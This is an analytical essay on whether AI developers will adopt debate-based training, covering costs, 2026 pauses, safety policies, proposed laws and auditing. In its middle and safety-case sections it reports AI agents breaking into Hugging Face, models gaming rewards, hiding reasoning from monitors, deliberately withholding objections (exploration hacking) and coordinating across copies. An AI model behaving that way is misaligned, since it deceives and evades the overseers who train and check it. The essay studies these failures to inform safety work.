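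The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* questions how much Anthropic lost by the November delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see pretraining begin. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

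The post also contains evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already told prospective investors in its October share prospectus that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. It also warned them that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, so it knew these risks when it chose to delay.

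Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more delay a company will accept if its rivals must accept it too. Some of the gap could also come from caution about an untested rule, since Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment.

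An earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), stated the aim of a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety and one company's good example puts pressure on the others. It concluded that this was no longer enough and that developers also had to slow the growth of capabilities.

### Why debate is harder to adopt than a pause

Limited debate would leave a company about as far behind as a six-week pause would. But a pause costs nothing more once it ends, and while it lasts the company can use its training chips for other work, such as serving customers. Debate would add an estimated $520 million to each training run on the scale of a late-2026 successor to Grok 4, and someone would have to defend that expense every time the company planned a new model.

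Most of the measures in 2026 also responded to a public event. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's customers, staff and regulators all wanted to know what the company would do about it. A training method that goes wrong on fuzzy tasks produces no such event, because research reports gradually become a little more persuasive and a little less accurate.

Still, the incidents had a cause that debate is meant to address. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in after the break-in, described the agents as seeking a high score rather than pursuing a longer-term scheme. OpenAI and Anthropic both partly blamed their reinforcement learning environments. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 kept believing it was in a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet, and that it was willing to do harm to complete its task. A critic rewarded for exposing this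 kind of behaviour might have made it less common.

The best-documented responses were containment and monitoring. OpenAI restricted its models' access to networks, and Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers onto security work since April. Companies can complete such measures within weeks and test them by having a model try to escape. To use debate, a company would have to change how it trains its models and then wait to learn whether the resulting model behaved better.

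OpenAI also changed its training. It began applying its main alignment techniques, including training models to be honest about their actions and limitations, at more stages of reinforcement learning. This is the closest precedent for one company adopting debate by itself, since the change affects every later training run and customers can't see it. OpenAI has not said how much the change costs, so it shows only that a company under pressure will alter its training without waiting for its rivals.

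### What companies' policies allow if rivals do not follow

All three companies have published policies that tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. Models with "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes to severe harm, also need safeguards during development.

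The 2025 update also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so this clause may change.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also said that their safeguards might depend on what other developers do. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since revised, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and urge the US government to act. In the February 2025 version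 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

These clauses fit the pessimistic argument about races, because each company foresaw that it might not keep up its safety measures if others did not. But in 2026 the companies acted less conditionally than their policies suggested. According to the blog *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, which the blog criticised in June, applied only if every rival did the same. The delay in November had no such condition, and OpenAI paused twice without waiting for anyone else.

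The clauses would do little to keep debate in place. They concern safeguards for models with particular dangerous capabilities, and a company that dropped debate from its training would not necessarily be lowering any of those safeguards, so it might have nothing to announce. But if the company had relied on debate in a safety case, as Buhl and colleagues propose, it would need a new argument that the model was safe. OpenAI introduced safety cases in 2026 and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release.

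### Pressure from employees

On November 24 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest models. Their two main concerns, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, were that reinforcement learning can teach advanced models to game their rewards and get around safeguards, and that models increasingly conceal their reasoning, sometimes with explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. Debate is meant to address the first problem, but it helps less with the second, at least while the judge and critic see only the finished answer.

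Some of the employees thought the problem could be fixed, others wanted training to stop, and some feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*.

Companies also have a private reason to pay for safety, which is to keep employees who care about it. The earlier break-even estimates left this out. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios in August that OpenAI would have lost more of its researchers without a pause. Its head of safety systems and its head of ethics had already left. If debate helped a company keep a few dozen researchers whom its rivals would hire, that could offset part of the lost time.

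Employees, unlike customers and rivals, can also see whether the company really trains its models by debate and whether it stops doing so when money or time runs short. There is little sign so far that they are asking for debate in particular. In 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow development across the industry if necessary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses that followed but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than each company deciding as it goes along.

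## Does adoption need an industry agreement or a law?

How much coordination debate needs depends on how much it costs. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on "alignment tax", Paul Christiano, who proposed debate together with Irving and Amodei, distinguishes two ways of dealing with such a tax. One is to get companies to pay it, by persuading them individually or by helping them to act together. The other is to reduce it, by advancing the algorithms that are easiest to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) discusses several ways of reducing the tax.

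Companies need less pressure to align their systems when the alignment tax is smaller. In the worst case, which the entry calls "Max Tax", aligning a system makes it useless, so companies can only choose between an unaligned system and none.

Debate's tax is much smaller than that, and research could reduce it further. If researchers halved the 1.4-month delay from limited debate, a company acting alone in Gan's model would need a safety gain of about 4% to break even, instead of about 8%. A modest improvement in the product could then be enough for a company to adopt debate without an industry agreement or a law.

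Outside pressure therefore matters less for debate on fuzzy tasks, where customers benefit, than for debates that mainly protect other people.

### A law that names debate

The most direct law would require large developers to train by debate. It would have to define debate precisely, because a company could otherwise comply with ten-word critiques, a judge that ignores the critic, or debates on 1% of its training tasks. But researchers have not settled the details that a definition would need. The 150-word limit that kept the critic under control in mathematics might be too short for explaining a subtle flaw in a research plan, and a limit written into law would be hard to change.

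Legislators might also choose the wrong version of debate. When Buhl and colleagues described in 2025 how debate could support a safety case, they had in mind prover-estimator debate, a protocol nobody had yet published. In 2026 Guan and Hou could not get small models to learn it. Their experiment was too limited to rule the protocol out, but a 2025 law requiring it would have made companies use a method that nobody had gotten to work.

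Andrew Freedman of Fathom makes a similar point about AI law in general, in a press release on the Capitol Releases site. Freedman argues that "freezing" detailed rules in place will not work because the technology is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, and would prefer competing independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world results.

A California bill would have made developers test their most powerful models. In 2024 Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, objected that developers of such a general-purpose technology could not really know what the bill required of them, according to Myrow's *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*. The governor vetoed the bill. A law that specifically required debate would be clearer, but legislators would have to make a technical choice that the evidence does not yet support.

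### Checking how a company trained its model

Such a law would also need inspectors who could tell whether a company had obeyed it. They could learn little from the finished model, because it gives ordinary answers. If the generator and critic shared weights, an inspector could ask the model to criticise a solution and see whether it argued like a trained critic. But a company could fake this with a little extra training, and an honest company that had used a separate critic would fail.

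Inspectors would therefore need access to the training itself. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing for research on capabilities, 19% for serving customers, and 4% for other research, which includes safety. They want governments to be able to limit the share for capabilities, and estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year.

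Their categories are too broad to show whether a developer used debate, because debate would be only one part of a training run. An auditor with more detailed figures could look for the computing used for critiques and verdicts, but that would not show whether the critic's reward opposed the generator's or whether the verdicts affected training.

An inspector working inside the company could find out more by

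- reading the code that calculates the rewards,
- recalculating the rewards for a random sample of debates,
- checking that the critic's weights changed during training, and
- confirming that the released model came from the run in the records.

There seems to be no published procedure for checking whether a company uses debate, but the necessary access is becoming more common. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who will have access similar to that of employees. Employees can also report a company that only pretends to use debate. Connecticut has a law that protects AI whistleblowers, according to Tam's article *United States* for the law firm Baker McKenzie.

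Even a thorough inspection would show only that the company had used debate, not whether the judge was good enough for debate to help.

### Requiring evidence of safety instead

A law could leave the method open and require a company to show that its model is safe. Buhl and colleagues set out what a company would have to prove if it relied on debate. Their example is the research agent in a sealed data centre, and the company must defend four claims:

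1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a set limit while the model is in use.
4. A model with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

A developer can support the claim that the debaters play well by showing that neither is still improving. Kenton and colleagues found this late in their mathematics run. But two debaters can stop improving without finding the best strategies, just as a chess player can plateau without learning an important opening.

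Buhl and colleagues worry most that a model might cause this deliberately, which researchers call exploration hacking. Suppose a model knows a kind of objection that would expose flaws it wants to keep. If it never raises that objection, training can never reward it for doing so. One proposed test is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not hiding a weakness. The test is less informative if the opponent is also holding back, which is a real possibility when both are copies of one model. Buhl and colleagues say they do not know how to get robust guarantees against exploration hacking, and call this a major gap.

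The claim about accuracy is hard to test because the developer doesn't know the correct answers to the questions that matter. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with a hypothetical procedure, too long to run in practice, in which a judge rules on every possible line of argument and counterargument. The developer has to show that a debate that follows just one line gives nearly the same answer as the full procedure, and that the full procedure is usually right.

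A debater might win with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can find. A false conclusion might also seem sound because a word changes meaning between parts of the argument. For example, one part might use "safe" to mean that a program passed its tests, and another to mean that the program can do no harm. A judge who sees only one part would not notice. Cross-examination can catch such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate cannot.

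The judges may also share a bias. Random mistakes tend to average out over a training run, but a mistake that most people make does not. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest things to secure. They suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be wrong.

Their protocol also requires that small errors in the estimated probabilities not change the final answer. They call this condition stability, and they had no evidence that it holds. Where it fails, the protocol gives no answer, which makes the system less useful but no less safe.

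The claim about the error rate depends on continuing to train the model by debate while it is in use. The developer defends the claim about harm by estimating how many bad actions sabotage would require and showing that the agent cannot take that many in one run.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent takes 2,000 actions per run, that one action in 1,000 is bad on average, and that sabotaging a research paper takes ten bad actions. The agent then takes an average of two bad actions per run. If bad actions occur independently, about one run in 20,000 will contain ten or more. If the rate is one in 200, more than half of all runs will.

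A model that chose when to misbehave could do much more damage at the lower rate. It could take ten bad actions in one run out of five and none in the others, and still average two per run. The developer therefore needs to limit errors within each run as well as on average. Buhl and colleagues also require that separate runs cannot coordinate, so the data centre is reset each time. They note, however, that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating.

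They conclude that the argument is "not that strong with current techniques" and expect that the most dangerous systems will not meet its low-stakes condition.

### Would a duty to show safety lead to debate?

A law requiring safety cases probably would not make companies adopt debate at first, because a company would choose the cheapest argument that the regulator accepted. Researchers have already sketched safety cases which argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm, or that monitoring and containment would stop it. OpenAI and Anthropic already pay for monitoring and containment. A company would need a safety case based on debate only when its models became too capable for those arguments to hold.

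The duty could still make debate more attractive to companies. If evidence from debate shortened a government review by six weeks, the time saved would make up for the delay from running a fifth of reinforcement learning as debate. This would work only if the regulator could tell a strong safety case from one that merely reads well. A company writing for an overworked regulator has much the same incentive as a model writing for a weak judge, which is to sound convincing whether or not it is right.

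The Institute for Security and Technology argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that a proposed requirement to test models before release would be effective only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. The proposal relies on private assessors, but the institute suggests that government assessment might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers.

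The law would also have to cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the research agent in the debate safety case. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced after the break-in at Hugging Face, covers only systems that companies offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That break-in began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

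### What current and proposed rules require

No law in force in the EU or the US states requires a company to use debate or any other particular training method.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a law requiring debate, because it makes providers of general-purpose models document their training techniques, their main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. Regulators can ask to see these documents. Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. For the most capable models, the code requires a safety framework and suitable measures against serious risks. One example it gives is fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests, but companies choose which measures to use. A company that used debate would have to record it, which would help inspectors, but neither the Act nor the code requires debate.

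US rules focus on safety plans, reports and outside checks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Tam summarises the state laws, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills in Congress.

| Measure | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
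| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish safety plans and report incidents |
| Illinois law | Audits begin in 2028 | Annual independent audits of compliance |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Publish risk plans, report incidents and submit to independent verifiers |
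| MONITOR Act | Federal bill | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Meet government safety standards and admit government evaluators |

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three federal proposals prescribes a training method. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require a licence for each advanced model but would leave the testing to independent organisations.

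The SAFE AI Act would create the most opportunity for debate to be adopted. Government evaluators inside each company would test models before the company used them internally or released them, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Debate before an AI judge might not count as human oversight, so a company might have to have people judge some of the debates. Making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others would give them another reason to pay for safer training. But most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months.

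*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could pass stricter laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a draft federal bill in June would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. That would have included a state law requiring developers to train models by debate. By November, the revised outline of the FRONTIER Act kept state laws that protect people more than the federal law would.

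Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, but it is unclear what they will do about AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### An agreement among companies

Companies could also agree among themselves to train models by debate, and they already have places to discuss it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), says the terms include monitoring models during training, a team to check that the monitoring works, and outside audits.

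The signatories of the AI accord agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and set minimum internal standards by January 31, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They could include training by debate in those standards, and the auditors could check for it. But the accord is voluntary, so a company could drop debate whenever it fell behind its competitors.

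A company that secretly skipped limited debate would save roughly $520 million on a large training run. If auditors had a one-in-five chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed $2.6 billion to make cheating unprofitable, even without counting the time saved. The AI Kill Switch Act would fine companies up to $2 million a day for violations, so even at the maximum rate a fine would take more than three and a half years to reach that amount. Losing customers or staff could add to the penalty, but only if they cared that the company had broken its promise.

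The number of companies that must join an agreement depends on how far debate sets back the developers that use it. Limited debate would leave the leading companies ahead of the open models, so they could agree on it among themselves. Full debate would erase that lead, so an agreement on it would need to include the makers of open models, many of them Chinese, who have not signed the accord.

US competition law forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and safety is not an automatic defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had said protected the public from unsafe structures. An agreement to use a common training method would look more like a technical standard, and courts usually weigh the benefits of standards against the harm to competition. The legal risk would be greater if companies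 also agreed on release dates or on how much to spend on training. A law that set the same requirement for every developer would avoid most of this risk.

Companies may also copy each other without any agreement. Amodei asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some candidates name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give its rivals a false idea of how much the practice matters. Thezvi also objects that a company that races ahead to set a good example makes its rivals race faster. This pressure from recruits could spread debate only if candidates knew which companies used it, and no company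 has said that it trains a released model by debate.

### The case against mandates

The Trump administration prefers companies to regulate themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In practice the administration is stricter. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR's requirement of approval before release would in effect write the administration's current approach into law.

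There are good arguments against mandating debate. The main evidence for debate comes from a few runs on mathematics, and a company forced to use it might spend less on a method that works better. A mandate would also cost some companies more than others. If all reinforcement learning had to use debate, training might cost about 2.4 times as much for a company like Cursor and twice as much for a developer that does its own pretraining. Legislators could exempt smaller companies, as the AI Kill Switch Act does by covering only systems that cost more than $100 million to train.

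In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all backed slower development. President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). One possible reason is that, in Gan's model, a delay hurts a company far less if its rivals accept it too. So a company's leaders could sincerely want a rule that they would not follow alone.

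Rivals abroad are a more serious concern, and Amodei shares it. He writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If every American developer lost 1.4 months and Chinese developers lost nothing, the average American lead of about seven months would shrink by a fifth. A loss of 5.2 months would shrink it by three quarters.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. If Chinese companies advanced only by copying, the American lead would not shrink. But they also do their own research, so the lead would probably shrink, but by less than the full delay. Even in the worst case, limited debate would leave most of the lead intact, so the concern about China is mainly a reason not to require full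 debate.

Others think these measures are too weak. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control" instead of slowing its development. Someone who holds that view would not accept better training as a reason to build such a system.

### Making debate cheaper for everyone

Governments could reduce the tax by funding research and publishing the results. This would not require inspectors or an agreement between rivals. Amodei notes that other companies can adopt a safety technique once someone has published it.

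Suppose public research lowered the cost multiplier for debate from three to two, perhaps through a more efficient sampling scheme. Running a fifth of reinforcement learning as debate would then add 10% to the cost of training instead of 20%, and the delay would fall from 1.4 months to 0.7. Five companies would each save about $260 million on a large run, or $1.3 billion in total. Any one of them would have less reason to fund the research than the five together, because it would save only its own $260 million and its rivals would benefit equally if it published.

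A tested set of instructions could also save each company months of learning to balance the generator and critic. But research cannot remove all of the extra cost of training by debate, because someone still has to pay for the critiques and verdicts.

The UK AI Security Institute already studies debate as part of its research programme. Buhl and colleagues call for better protocols, tests of whether training reliably teaches models to debate well, and models deliberately trained to hold back, so that researchers can practise detecting exploration hacking. In the US, the package of bills that began with the June draft also covers federal funding for AI research. The House Science Committee approved its share of the bills this summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

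A trial on fuzzy tasks would be a good use of public money, because it would produce the evidence that companies most need and have little reason to share. Researchers could train one model by debate and another with a well-maintained rubric, using the same amount of computing for each. Experts would then grade 5,000 answers without knowing which model wrote them. At half an hour per answer and $200 an hour, the grading would cost $500,000. The training would probably cost more, but researchers could reduce that cost by starting with models much smaller than the ones companies sell.
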